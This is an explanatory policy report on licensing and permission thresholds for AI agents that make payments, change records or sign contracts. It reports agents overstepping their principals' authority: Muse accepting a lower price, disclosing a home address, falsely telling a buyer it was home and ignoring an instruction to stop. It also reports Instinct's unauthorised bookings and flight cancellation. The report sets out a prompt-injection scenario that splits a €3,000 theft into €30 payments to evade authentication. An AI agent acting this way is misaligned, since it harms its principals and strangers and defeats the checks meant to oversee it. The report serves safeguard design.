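# Pre-deployment safety thresholds for AI agents that make payments, modify records or sign contracts

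## AI agents that act, and what it means to require permission first

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a database. Agents now spend their users' money, change bookings and business records, and agree terms with strangers, often with little or no human approval. A pre-deployment safety threshold is a rule that requires such an agent, or whoever runs it, to get permission before doing these things, and makes permission depend on reaching a stated level of safety. People usually compare these rules to driver licensing and food inspection.

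Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025 as a watershed. Operator used a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Kolt contrasts language models as "copilots", which produce content on request, with agents as "autopilots", which act for their users. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that agents deal directly with the outside world, for instance with an airline's website, whereas chatbots deal only with their users. They add that agents can work from loose instructions, unlike traditional software, which needs exact ones.

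An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The agent provider offers the agent to others, whether or not the provider built the underlying model. The deployer puts the agent to use, and the counterparty is the bank, shop, registry or contracting party it deals with. When someone sets up Meta's agent Muse to buy shoes, Meta is the agent provider, the buyer is both deployer and principal, and the shoe shop is the counterparty. The term "high-power action" covers payments, contracts and changes to records, all of which alter someone's money, records or legal obligations.

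### How an agent pays, changes a record or makes a contract

A language model produces text, so it needs an intermediary to affect anything. This is usually a tool call, in which the model writes a command in a fixed format, and ordinary software around the model runs it and returns the result.

Approval systems are most developed for payments. Many agents pay through Link, a consumer wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* gives "Buy me this book from Stripe Press" as a sample instruction. The agent first works out how the seller takes payment, then creates a spend request for a specific amount at that seller. Once the customer approves the request, Link returns a credential that works once, for that purchase, as Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains. The agent never sees the customer's card number. Muse also pays this way. Its users approve the total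 in the chat, and if a shop does not accept Link, Stripe issues Muse a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase.

Changing a record can take much less. The principal connects an account and gives the agent write access, so it can alter data as well as read it. The agent then turns a loose instruction into a command that overwrites or deletes an entry, and the receiving system generally treats that command as if it came from the account holder. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, do this sort of work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of a volunteer event with a scheduling conflict, where the agent helps rearrange the shifts. This changes the hours of third parties, the volunteers, without involving a payment for anyone to approve.

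A message may be enough to form a contract. Suppose someone asks an agent to help sell a used keyboard, and the agent replies "yes" to one of the offers. It sends that acceptance with the same tool it would use to tell a buyer the keyboard is "still available". Software therefore cannot identify the acceptance by checking which tool the agent used, and has to interpret the words in the message.

The law does not clearly settle whom that "yes" binds. Under the standard American definition, which Kolt quotes, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so the definition does not fit them as it stands. Kolt lists the practical questions that follow: what limits on the agent's conduct are implicit in a broad instruction, when the agent must come back for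 consent, and who is liable for harm.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, according to what Meta's chief executive told analysts, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October. A quarter of them, or at least 2.5 million people, use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Spending exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it will earn more as its agent buys more. This is a reason to be wary of leaving the safety standard to the provider alone.

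OpenAI launched Dots the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December extended them to its $20 plan and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that browse, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. Smaller products are multiplying too. *Data* (Konrad, 2026) reports that Link powered about 70 agents in September and about 200 by mid-October, though agents remain a small part of Link, a wallet with 300 million users.

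Businesses are moving in the same direction. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mercury, which provides banking services to companies, began issuing payment cards to AI agents in August 2026, so an agent no longer uses an employee's card. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a shopper's agent deal with a shop's agent. Such a sale might have no human on either side at the moment of agreement.

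### Three failures

Instinct, a startup whose assistant competes with Muse and Dots, supplies the payment case. Its agent ran up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant for a user, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), which also tells of reservations that users had not authorised. The sum is small, and a restaurant can waive such a fee if it chooses. What makes the case useful is the route the money took. A table often costs nothing at the moment of booking, so a safeguard that waits for a purchase total has nothing to put before the user, and the charge falls due only when nobody turns up. (A reporter had a narrower escape with a larger amount, in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*.)

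Better records only partly address the problem of unwanted payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant received, for use in transaction disputes. But as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out, this record helps little when an agent buys something its principal never approved.

The record case also involves Instinct. Direct Message News reports that the agent cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query. An agent can cancel a booking with one command, but getting the seat back depends on the airline, which may since have sold it or raised the fare. A company that lets an agent change the company's own database can undo a mistake more easily, provided that it kept a copy. Chan and colleagues propose building "rollbacks", mechanisms that void or undo an agent's actions, and give updates to pay and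 internal data as examples of decisions that rollbacks could reverse. A rollback inside one firm cannot restore a record that belongs to somebody else.

The contract case has the fullest account. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a used keyboard. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, recounts from Robb's screenshots that the agent negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* adds that the price was lower than Robb had agreed to take, and that the buyer drove to the building in Toronto with his wife and daughter. When the buyer wrote from outside, the agent replied "Yep I'm here!" although Robb was out. The messages came from Robb's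 own account in the first person, so the buyer had no reason to suspect that software was writing them.

A family made a wasted trip and, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Robb lost the sale. A seller can apologise and withdraw from a deal over a keyboard, but can't undo the disclosure of an address once a stranger has read it. Robb says he then explicitly told the agent to stop sharing the address, but when he tested the instruction with friends, the agent shared it again.

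It is not clear that Muse exceeded its permissions. Robb had allowed it to manage conversations with buyers and had supplied the address as the pickup location, and Meta was still investigating at the end of September. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system called Sentinel that sits between the agent and the internet. Sentinel separates read access from write access, grants permissions for a limited time, and pauses for the user's approval before anything consequential. Every action leaves an audit trail. Perhaps Sentinel did not class accepting an offer as consequential, or perhaps Robb's earlier permission covered it. In either case, Muse relied on a general grant of authority to make a decision that Robb expected to make himself.

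These cases show that such failures happen in products on general sale, but only measured failure rates can show how often.

### Registration, certification, licence and inspection

People who want rules for agents often use these four words loosely. They ask for different things.

| | What it requires | Does it test quality? | May the activity go on without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry in a record of who is responsible for the agent | No | Only if the law makes entry optional |
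| Certification | An assessor's statement that the agent met a standard | Yes | Yes, unless a law or a counterparty insists on it |
| Licence | Permission from an authority, which can withdraw it | Usually, as a condition | No |
| Inspection | Access for a checker, often repeatedly | Yes, often after the activity has begun | Yes, until a failed check leads to an order to stop |

Hadfield (2024) made an early case for registration in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, noting that a worker must show identification and a new company must file a name, an address and someone to sue, while an AI agent could start doing business anywhere without such requirements. Hadfield proposed that agents which transact autonomously online should register, and that anyone dealing with one should have to verify its registration, much as banks verify the companies that open accounts. Chan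 and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legally responsible person to a car's number plate. A plate helps the victim of a collision find the owner, but it doesn't show whether the brakes work. In Robb's case, registration would have let the buyer find out that he was dealing with software, and whose it was, if he had thought to check, but it would not have stopped the message.

Chan and colleagues describe a scheme for certifying the quality of agents. Certificates would cover, for example, which tools an agent can reach, what data it collects and how much autonomy it is allowed, and the issuer could revoke them. They could matter even where no law requires them, because shops and other agents could refuse to deal with an uncertified agent, much as browsers warn people away from websites that lack a secure connection. However, a counterparty eager for the sale can deal with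 an uncertified agent anyway.

A licensing requirement makes it unlawful to carry out an activity without a licence. Compulsory registration also bars unregistered operators, but it only records who is responsible, whereas an authority can refuse or withdraw a licence because the agent is unsafe. Inspection can be used alone or to check that a licensed agent is still safe, since an agent that passed a test in March may behave differently by June.

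### What a licence could attach to

"Licensing AI agents" could mean licensing the agent, the person who uses it, the firm that offers it, or an individual action it takes. Robb's keyboard shows how much these options differ.

An exam for a user licence might have taught Robb not to hand over an address before a sale, but he could not have trained Muse to obey when he told it to stop sharing one. User licensing makes most sense where the outcome depends on the user's skill, but the appeal of an agent is that the user does not have to direct it.

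If the agent itself needed a licence, an assessor would have tested Muse before its release, perhaps by running thousands of mock sales and counting the offers it accepted without authority. This would address the fault more directly, but it is hard to define what is being licensed. Chan and colleagues distinguish the model from an "agent instance", which is the model running for a particular user with that user's tools, memory and history. Two instances of the same model, they note, may behave differently enough to justify different treatment. Hadfield adds that software can copy itself, disappear and reconstitute itself, so the law would have to draw an artificial boundary around each agent, as it already does around companies. An agent's underlying models can also change. In November 2026 OpenAI began routing tasks in Dots to different models, so an approval granted at the September launch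 would no longer have quite matched the product two months later.

Licensing the firm avoids that problem, because Meta remains the same company when its models change. A regulator could demand Meta's test results and incident reports, order a fix, and suspend its right to offer agents if it didn't make one. But licensing a firm is a less direct check on each agent, and a well-run firm can still release a bad product. Someone who builds an agent for private use may also have no firm to license.

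Permission can also be required for each action, when the agent tries to pay, file or accept. Stripe's spend request already works this way for purchases, and in principle so does Sentinel, although in both the principal gives permission and no public authority is involved. A check on each action would have caught the accepted offer regardless of the qualities of the user, the agent or the firm, provided that the system recognised it as an acceptance. But too many checks return the work to the person who wanted to be rid of it. The four approaches can be combined, so a law could license firms and still require approval for each large payment.

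### The trigger threshold and the pass mark

The word "threshold" covers two separate decisions. The trigger threshold is the point at which an action or a deployment becomes serious enough to need permission. The pass mark is the measured level of safety that an agent must reach to get that permission. For example, a rule that agents moving more than $1,000 need a licence sets a trigger but doesn't specify how safe those agents must be. A rule that no more than one purchase in 10,000 may go against the principal's instructions sets a pass mark, and a trigger is still needed to determine who must meet it.

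A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. If an agent takes *N* high-power actions in a period, each goes wrong with probability *p*, and the average loss when one does is *L*, then the expected loss is

*N* × *p* × *L*.

A trigger based on scale and stakes depends on *N* and *L*, while the pass mark limits *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that one purchase in a thousand goes wrong and that each bad purchase loses $200, roughly the average Muse purchase. A person whose agent buys one thing a week can expect a bad purchase about once every 19 years, an average loss of about $10 a year. If 2.5 million people each make one purchase a week through the same product, 2,500 purchases go wrong and $500,000 is lost every week. The error rate is the same in both cases, but most people would want a regulator to look at only the second. The formula is limited because an average can hide a rare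 ruinous transfer, and a leaked home address has no obvious dollar value.

Separating the decisions also shows which one each objection is about. The objection that licensing would crush hobbyists is about the trigger, and can be answered by raising it. Changing the trigger would not answer the objection that no test can establish how an agent will behave once deployed, because that objection is about the pass mark.

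"Pre-deployment" can mean before release, when a provider first offers the agent to anyone, or before the first high-power action, when a particular agent is about to pay, file or sign for a particular principal. OpenAI released Dots in September, but a Dot cannot spend money until its user links a means of payment, which may happen months later or never. A single check before release covers every user, but the assessor has to guess which accounts, tools and instructions each user will supply. Checking before the first high-power action lets the assessor examine the actual set-up, but the check has to be repeated for millions of people. A hobbyist might also build an agent at home from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. In that case there may be no product release to regulate, and the first payment is the earliest point at which an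 outsider could ask for a permit.

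## Which actions would need permission

The simplest trigger threshold is based on the type of action, so any agent that can pay, change a record or make a contract needs permission, whatever the amount. Lawmakers could also measure the value at stake, how easily someone can reverse the action, how much the agent does in total, how many people it affects, and how much a human still approves. No single measure works for all high-power actions.

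| Variable | Payments | Records | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Catches every purchase, down to a cup of coffee | Catches a corrected typo along with a deleted allergy | Catches an acceptance only if software recognises it as one |
| Value | Catches large transfers; misses split ones and fees that fall due later | Misses most harm, since few entries carry a price | Catches the stated price; misses renewals and penalty clauses |
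| Reversibility | Catches transfers that a bank cannot recall; goes easier on refundable card purchases | Separates a file with saved versions from a register that strangers rely on | Exempts deals with a cooling-off period; misses what the agent disclosed while negotiating |
| Cumulative volume | Catches splitting, if one counter covers every account | Catches mass edits; misses one disastrous edit | Catches a flood of small orders; misses one bad lease |
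| People affected | Catches a payroll run; misses one person's emptied savings | Catches edits to a shared database; misses an error in one patient's chart | Catches terms offered to thousands; misses a single ruinous deal |
| Human approval | Catches unattended spending; misses approvals that nobody reads | Catches unattended edits; misses a long list of changes approved at once | Catches replies sent unseen; misses a broad permission given weeks earlier |

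The type of action is the easiest of these to apply before release, because a provider knows whether it has given its agent a payment tool. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, takes this approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as covering consumer tools that can transact, communicate, manage accounts and interact with online services, and as setting up a registration scheme for their providers at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Including communication makes the category broad enough that it could cover an agent that only sends birthday greetings. A limit on value would narrow the coverage, and payments law has included such limits for years.

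### When an EU payment can skip authentication

European Union law normally requires "strong customer authentication" for an electronic payment. The bank or other payment provider must confirm who is paying using at least two of these kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed rules. For remote payments, the check must also produce a code specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

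Article 16 lets a provider skip the check for a remote payment of no more than €30 if the payer's earlier remote payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The British version, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, sets the limits at £25, £85 and five payments. The exemption is optional, so a bank can still require a fingerprint for a €5 purchase.

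The cumulative condition matters more for an agent than for a person because an agent can easily make a hundred payments in a row. Suppose that, in a prompt injection attack, hidden text on a web page causes an agent to send €3,000 to a stranger in 100 payments of €30. If the law had only the €30 limit, every payment would be exempt and the whole €3,000 could be sent without a check.

With the €100 cap, the first four payments go through because the earlier payments total only €90 when the fourth is made. By the fifth, they total €120, so the provider must authenticate. If the account holder refuses, the loss stops at €120. A provider that uses the five-payment limit instead can let six payments through, because the limit applies only to previous payments, and the loss stops at €180. An account holder who approved every request would face 20 checks under the €100 cap, or 14 under the five-payment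 limit, before losing the full €3,000.

This protection has two gaps. One is that each payment instrument, such as a card, has its own count. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, says this in *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*. It also explains that the limits apply to the account holder, and that a person authorised to use the account does not get a separate allowance. By the same reasoning, adding an agent to an account should not create a new allowance. But an agent with 25 cards could still make four €30 payments on each and move the entire €3,000 unchecked, provided that the bank's fraud monitoring flagged nothing. This matters for products that issue a new virtual card for each purchase. A cap meant for agents would have to cover all of the principal's cards and accounts, which no single bank can see.

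The other gap is that the provider must show the account holder the amount and payee of the payment being authenticated, but not that it is the fifth €30 payment in two minutes. Someone who would refuse a €3,000 payment may well approve one of €30. For payments submitted together as a batch, the authentication code does have to match the total. The agent could also pass the check itself if its user has given it the password and access to the messages containing the bank's codes.

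### Higher limits for providers with little fraud

Under Article 18, a provider can skip authentication on remote payments of up to €500 if it keeps its fraud rate low enough. The limits remain those in the regulation's annex:

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
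| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. It includes payments made with or without authentication, and it counts stolen money even if the provider later recovers it. A provider with €1 billion of remote card payments in that period could have up to €1.3 million of fraud and still use the €100 limit, but could have only up to €100,000 to use the €500 limit.

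For a payment to qualify, the provider must have a low enough fraud rate, score the payment in real time, and find no abnormal spending, malware, unusual device information or suspicious location. Auditors examine the fraud figures every year. If the rate goes over the maximum, the provider must tell the regulator immediately. If it stays over for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for that band until the rate has been back within the limit for one quarter.

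A permission system for agents could copy this design, which ties the trigger threshold to a pass mark. A new agent would have no track record, so it would start with a low limit on unattended spending. The limit would rise as the agent's measured error rate fell, and drop if the rate rose again. The regulator would not have to guess at the start how safe the agent would be.

However, the rate would have to count purchases that went against the principal's instructions, because a fraud rate could miss them. The law firm Ashurst explains that under current EU law a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the provider. If a user has agreed that the agent's instructions count as consent, a purchase of the wrong laptop may be an authorised payment and so be left out of the fraud figures. Someone would need to identify and report such purchases before they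 could be counted.

Some exemptions have no limit on value. Once a payer has authenticated to add a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries, the provider can allow later payments to that payee without authenticating the payer again. It can do the same for a series of equal payments to the same payee. Companies can use dedicated payment systems without the usual authentication if the regulator is satisfied that the systems are equally secure. These exemptions rely on someone vetting the payee or the system beforehand, which is a sensible alternative to a spending limit for agents. An agent that can pay only the electricity company can't do much damage even with a large balance, though it could still pay the same bill twice.

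All these rules predate consumer agents. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) states that the EU has no special regime for them, so the ordinary rules apply. It recommends that firms limit how much an agent can spend, how often and with whom, and require a fresh check when the agent goes outside those limits. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, considers the authentication rules a poor fit for software that makes many payments on someone's behalf. Lewis Silkin (2026) report that the British government, in a July 2026 consultation, acknowledged that the payments framework was not designed for autonomous AI and asked whether its concepts of consent and liability still work.

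The EU figures will probably change, but not soon. On 29 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to give the text its second reading, as Berryman (2026) pointed out a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. Most of the regulation's measures would start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report of the vote by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The regulation leaves the exact limits to standards that the EBA will draft. A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR* notes that these standards may set different thresholds for consumers and businesses.

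The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which negotiators agreed on in April, requires authentication when a payer raises a spending limit or changes contact information online, even though no money moves. That would make it harder for an agent to loosen its own restrictions before it spends. The proposal also exempts payments that the payee starts without the payer's involvement, although setting up the arrangement remotely through a payment provider requires a check. A purchase could therefore need authentication if the buyer's agent sends the money, but not if the shop's agent collects it under an earlier agreement. When software acts on both sides, the two companies could choose the route with fewer checks.

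### Records and the people who rely on them

Whether an agent needs permission to change a record should depend on who relies on the record and whether anyone can undo what they do because of it. These are better guides than the monetary value of the change. Changing one digit of a supplier's bank account number costs nothing, but the company's next payment may then go to the wrong person.

| Record | Who relies on it | Can someone restore the entry? | What may remain after the correction |
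|---|---|---|---|
| Draft document | The writer and a few colleagues | Yes, from a saved version | Usually nothing |
| Company ledger | Managers, auditors, lenders, tax authorities | Yes, usually with a new entry that cancels the old one | Money already paid out, a tax return already filed |
| Medical record | Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, the patient | Usually, with an amendment that keeps the original visible | A drug already given |
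| Land register | Buyers, mortgage lenders, courts, the public | Only through the registry or a court | A sale or loan made on the strength of the entry |

Most software can restore an old value, but people may act on the wrong one in the meantime. Suppose an agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record. Restoring the entry solves the problem if a nurse notices before anyone prescribes, but an hour later a doctor may already have prescribed penicillin. The rollbacks that Chan and colleagues propose would therefore help most when some time passes before anyone relies on an agent's edit. A hospital could create that delay by having the agent propose changes that take effect only when a clinician accepts them.

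Land registers are different because an entry can itself create the right, so restoring a backup of the database would not settle who owns the land. In England and Wales, registration generally makes someone the legal owner even if the transfer behind it was defective. The registrar or a court can correct a mistake, but the law restricts corrections that would disadvantage an owner in possession, and the person who loses out may receive compensation instead of the land.

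Whether an agent needs permission should probably depend on the class of record it can change. An agent that edits drafts should need none. An agent with access to a ledger should need permission once it can overwrite entries that lead to payments or official filings, but one that only suggests entries for an accountant to post could be exempt. For medical records and land registers, an agent should need permission before its first live change, whatever the volume, because one wrong entry can do serious harm. Counting the people affected would be a poor test because it would rank a spelling correction in a newsletter with 10,000 readers as more serious than a wrong dose in one patient's chart.

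### How software can already bind its user to a contract

American law recognised contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, such a program can form a contract with a person or with another program. Two programs can do so even if no human knew about their actions or looked at the terms.

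The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but it explicitly requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under both statutes, the ordinary rules on offer, acceptance, mistake and fraud still apply, so an automated deal can still be invalid.

The Uniform Act treats a program as a tool and its user as responsible for what the tool does. That was easy to accept for a website that sells at listed prices, because the owner chose every price in advance. According to the official commentary, software might one day act autonomously, and adapting the definition would then be up to the courts. A language model that negotiates the sale of a keyboard at a price its user never entered is close to that case.

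The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes those actions to whoever uses the system to carry them out. However, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

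Whether Matt Robb is bound by his agent's sale of his keyboard depends largely on what the buyer could tell. If the agent had accepted $5 for an instrument worth several hundred dollars, the buyer should have suspected a mistake, and under the model law might not have been able to hold Robb to the deal. But the agent accepted a plausible price, so the buyer had no reason to doubt it. A private instruction to the agent not to go below a certain price would not have changed that, because the buyer could not see it.

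Greenwood and Stern argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that users should define an agent's authority clearly from the outset, because agency law binds a principal to what the agent does within that authority. This works best if the counterparty can see the limits. Linklaters' *Agentic payments* still treats as unsettled whether AI agents can make valid agreements without direct human involvement, and what happens when an agent does something its user never contemplated. The American statutes largely settle whether such agreements are valid, but they leave courts to decide whether a particular unexpected action is legally attributable to the user.

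A trigger for contracts can't depend on price alone. A free trial costs nothing when the agent accepts it, and a confidentiality agreement may never involve a payment. Better criteria are how long the obligation lasts, whether it renews automatically, whether the user's liability is capped and whether the user can cancel. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but the right has exceptions, including hotel bookings for specific dates, and it does not cover sales between private individuals. A low-value purchase with a right to cancel could reasonably be exempt from the permit requirement, but an agent that signs leases should need permission even if it signs only one.

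### Human approval and the five levels of autonomy

The case for requiring a permit is weaker if a person approves every action. But a person may approve only a general instruction. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Someone has approved this arrangement but not the individual payments. A law has to specify whether approving the arrangement is enough or whether a person must approve each payment.

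Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a scale for describing such differences. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to act without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. Booking a flight illustrates them:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user does the planning and the booking. The agent helps when asked, for example by comparing two fares.
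- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent share the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks about preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, though perhaps not take over directly.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on something consequential, such as the payment.
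- **Level 5, observer.** The agent books the flight by itself. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Stripe's spend request puts the customer at level 4. Muse's safeguards should have put Robb at that level too, but in the keyboard sale he was closer to an observer.

The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision has high autonomy but low agency. The autonomy level alone therefore can't determine whether an agent needs a permit. A level 4 agent with access to a company's bank account might need one, even though a level 5 agent that only runs a calculator does not.

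The proposed "autonomy certificate" partly addresses this by stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent to an outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. With it comes an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent will behave at the stated level and no higher. The outside body runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. If not, the developer has to revise the agent or the case. A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it. Minor updates get a faster review.

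A proposed "assisted evaluation" would set an agent's level by the kind of help it needs to succeed. The assessor picks a success rate, *T*, and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches *T*, it is level 5. If it falls short, a standby user gives the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections, then of level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds.

This procedure has a serious flaw as a trigger threshold, because it may give a reckless agent a lower level than a careful agent that gets everything right. An agent that never asks before paying and often pays the wrong person would fail the unaided round, and the assessor would then add help until it succeeded. The resulting level could be too low to require a permit, even though the reckless agent is the more important one to catch. The assessor would also have to record what each agent did without help,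 in particular whether it stopped before a payment or went ahead.

The authors acknowledge a further problem with level 4. Users who lose interest may approve without reading, and the agent may not know which actions are consequential enough to ask about. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses a similar risk to one that earns money alone. Greenwood and Stern have similar doubts, since many people barely skim terms of service before accepting them. If a law exempted any agent with an approval button, providers would have a reason to add one even if users didn't read what they were approving. The exemption should depend on evidence that users refuse bad requests, for example from tests in which the assessor inserts a wrong payee.

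### The Autonomy Passport

*AI Agents* (2025), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, recommends that Congress create an "Autonomy Passport". Whether an agent needed one would depend mainly on what it can do. Before releasing an agent with advanced capabilities, such as handling money, controlling devices or running code, a company would have to register it in a federal system. The entry would state what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it for safety and whom to contact in an emergency.

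Alongside the passport, the group proposes digital guardrails that would limit high-capability agents to pre-approved actions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could quickly suspend a deployment that caused problems. A relevant professional, such as a doctor, compliance officer or grid engineer, would have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

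The passport is mostly a form of registration. The company reports how it tested the agent, but the summary of the proposal gives no score that the agent must reach. The power to suspend makes the passport closer to a licence. "Running code", one of the triggers, covers many harmless products, including assistants that write a short program to draw a chart. Changing records and signing contracts are not among the named examples, although the words "such as" leave room for them. The rule on large sums would miss the €3,000 in €30 payments unless it counted them together.

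### A coding agent that can reach a payment account

Suppose a small online shop uses an AI agent to repair its website. The provider sells the agent as a coding tool that edits files and runs programs. The shop's server also stores a key that the website uses to issue refunds from the shop's payment account. Any program on the server can use that key, so the agent can send refunds, although nobody gave it a payment tool or thought of it as handling money.

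The Autonomy Passport would cover this agent because it runs code. But the provider would fill in the agent's entry before release, without knowing about the shop's key, and would describe it as a coding tool. The guardrails would help only if they specifically blocked the payment service. If "run a program" is pre-approved, so is running a program that issues a hundred refunds, and none of the refunds is large enough to need a professional's approval. The government could suspend the agent once it learned of the problem, but this might also stop thousands of other customers from using the agent to fix their websites.

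An autonomy certificate would work better in theory. The proposal's example of a change that may require renewal is a new tool that can manipulate a database, and access to a payment account is at least as significant. But the developer is responsible for renewing the certificate, while the shop stored the key. The autonomy level wouldn't show the change either, since the agent could be at level 4, asking for approval of important commands, both before and after it. A programmer who had already approved sixty commands that afternoon might approve the refunds too.

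Both schemes describe the product as it leaves the provider, but the risk here comes from how the shop installed it. The permission requirement should therefore depend on which accounts and records an agent can reach, and whoever connects the agent to them should have to report the connection. The simplest way for the shop to avoid the requirement would be to run the agent on a copy of the website without the payment key. If the shop leaves the key in place, the agent would need permission to make payments, with a single cap on its total refunds.

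## What driver licensing shows

A driving test lets the state check someone's competence before they do something that could hurt strangers, and the state can take away their licence if they drive badly. But the test is only one part of the system that governs driving, and each part would need a counterpart for agents.

| Part of the driving system | What it does | Closest counterpart for agents | Where the match fails |
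|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's test | Checks one person's skill before they drive alone | A test before the agent's first payment, edit or contract | One test has to cover every copy of the agent |
| Registration and plates | Link a vehicle to someone responsible | An identifier that links an agent to a person or firm | Anyone can see a plate, but Matt Robb's buyer saw only Robb's name |
| Vehicle safety standards | Set requirements for brakes, lights and so on | Requirements for spending caps, logs and off-switches | Engineers can measure a braking distance, but have no agreed measure of obedience to instructions |
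| Compulsory insurance | Pays victims when the driver can't | Insurance for losses that an agent causes | No general legal requirement exists |
| Higher licence classes | Demand more of people who drive lorries or carry hazardous loads | Separate permission for large transfers, medical records or leases | A lorry's weight limit is fixed, but an agent's reach grows when someone connects an account |
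| Penalties and suspension | Record offences and remove repeat offenders | Incident records and a power to suspend | No public authority keeps a driving record for agents |

In the United States, a driver needs a commercial licence to drive a lorry rated above 26,000 pounds, and a further endorsement, with a background check, to carry hazardous materials. The closest equivalent in payments is the EU rule that lets providers with less fraud skip authentication on larger sums. A lorry's weight rating is marked on the vehicle, but an agent can move into a higher-risk class without anyone noticing, as the online shop's coding agent did when it gained access to a payment key.

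Penalties are the part of driver licensing that carries over least well to AI agents. A careless driver collects points that stay with them when they change cars. If an authority kept such a record for agents, it would have to decide whether the points belonged to the model, the provider or the user's set-up. If they belonged only to the model, a provider could escape them by releasing a new version.

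### Drivers without a valid licence

Unlicensed drivers cause more than their share of fatal crashes, but the risk is hard to measure because nobody records how far they drive. Brar (2012), in *Estimation of Fatal Crash Rates for Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers in California*, used crashes between two vehicles to get around this. If only one driver is at fault, the innocent one is roughly a random pick from the people on the road. Each group's crash involvement ratio is therefore

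share of at-fault drivers ÷ share of innocent drivers.

From 1987 to 2009, the ratio was 0.86 for drivers with a valid licence, 2.23 for those with a suspended or revoked licence, and 2.34 for unlicensed drivers. Relative to how much they drove, unlicensed drivers were 2.73 times as likely as validly licensed drivers to cause a fatal crash, and those with a suspended or revoked licence were 2.60 times as likely.

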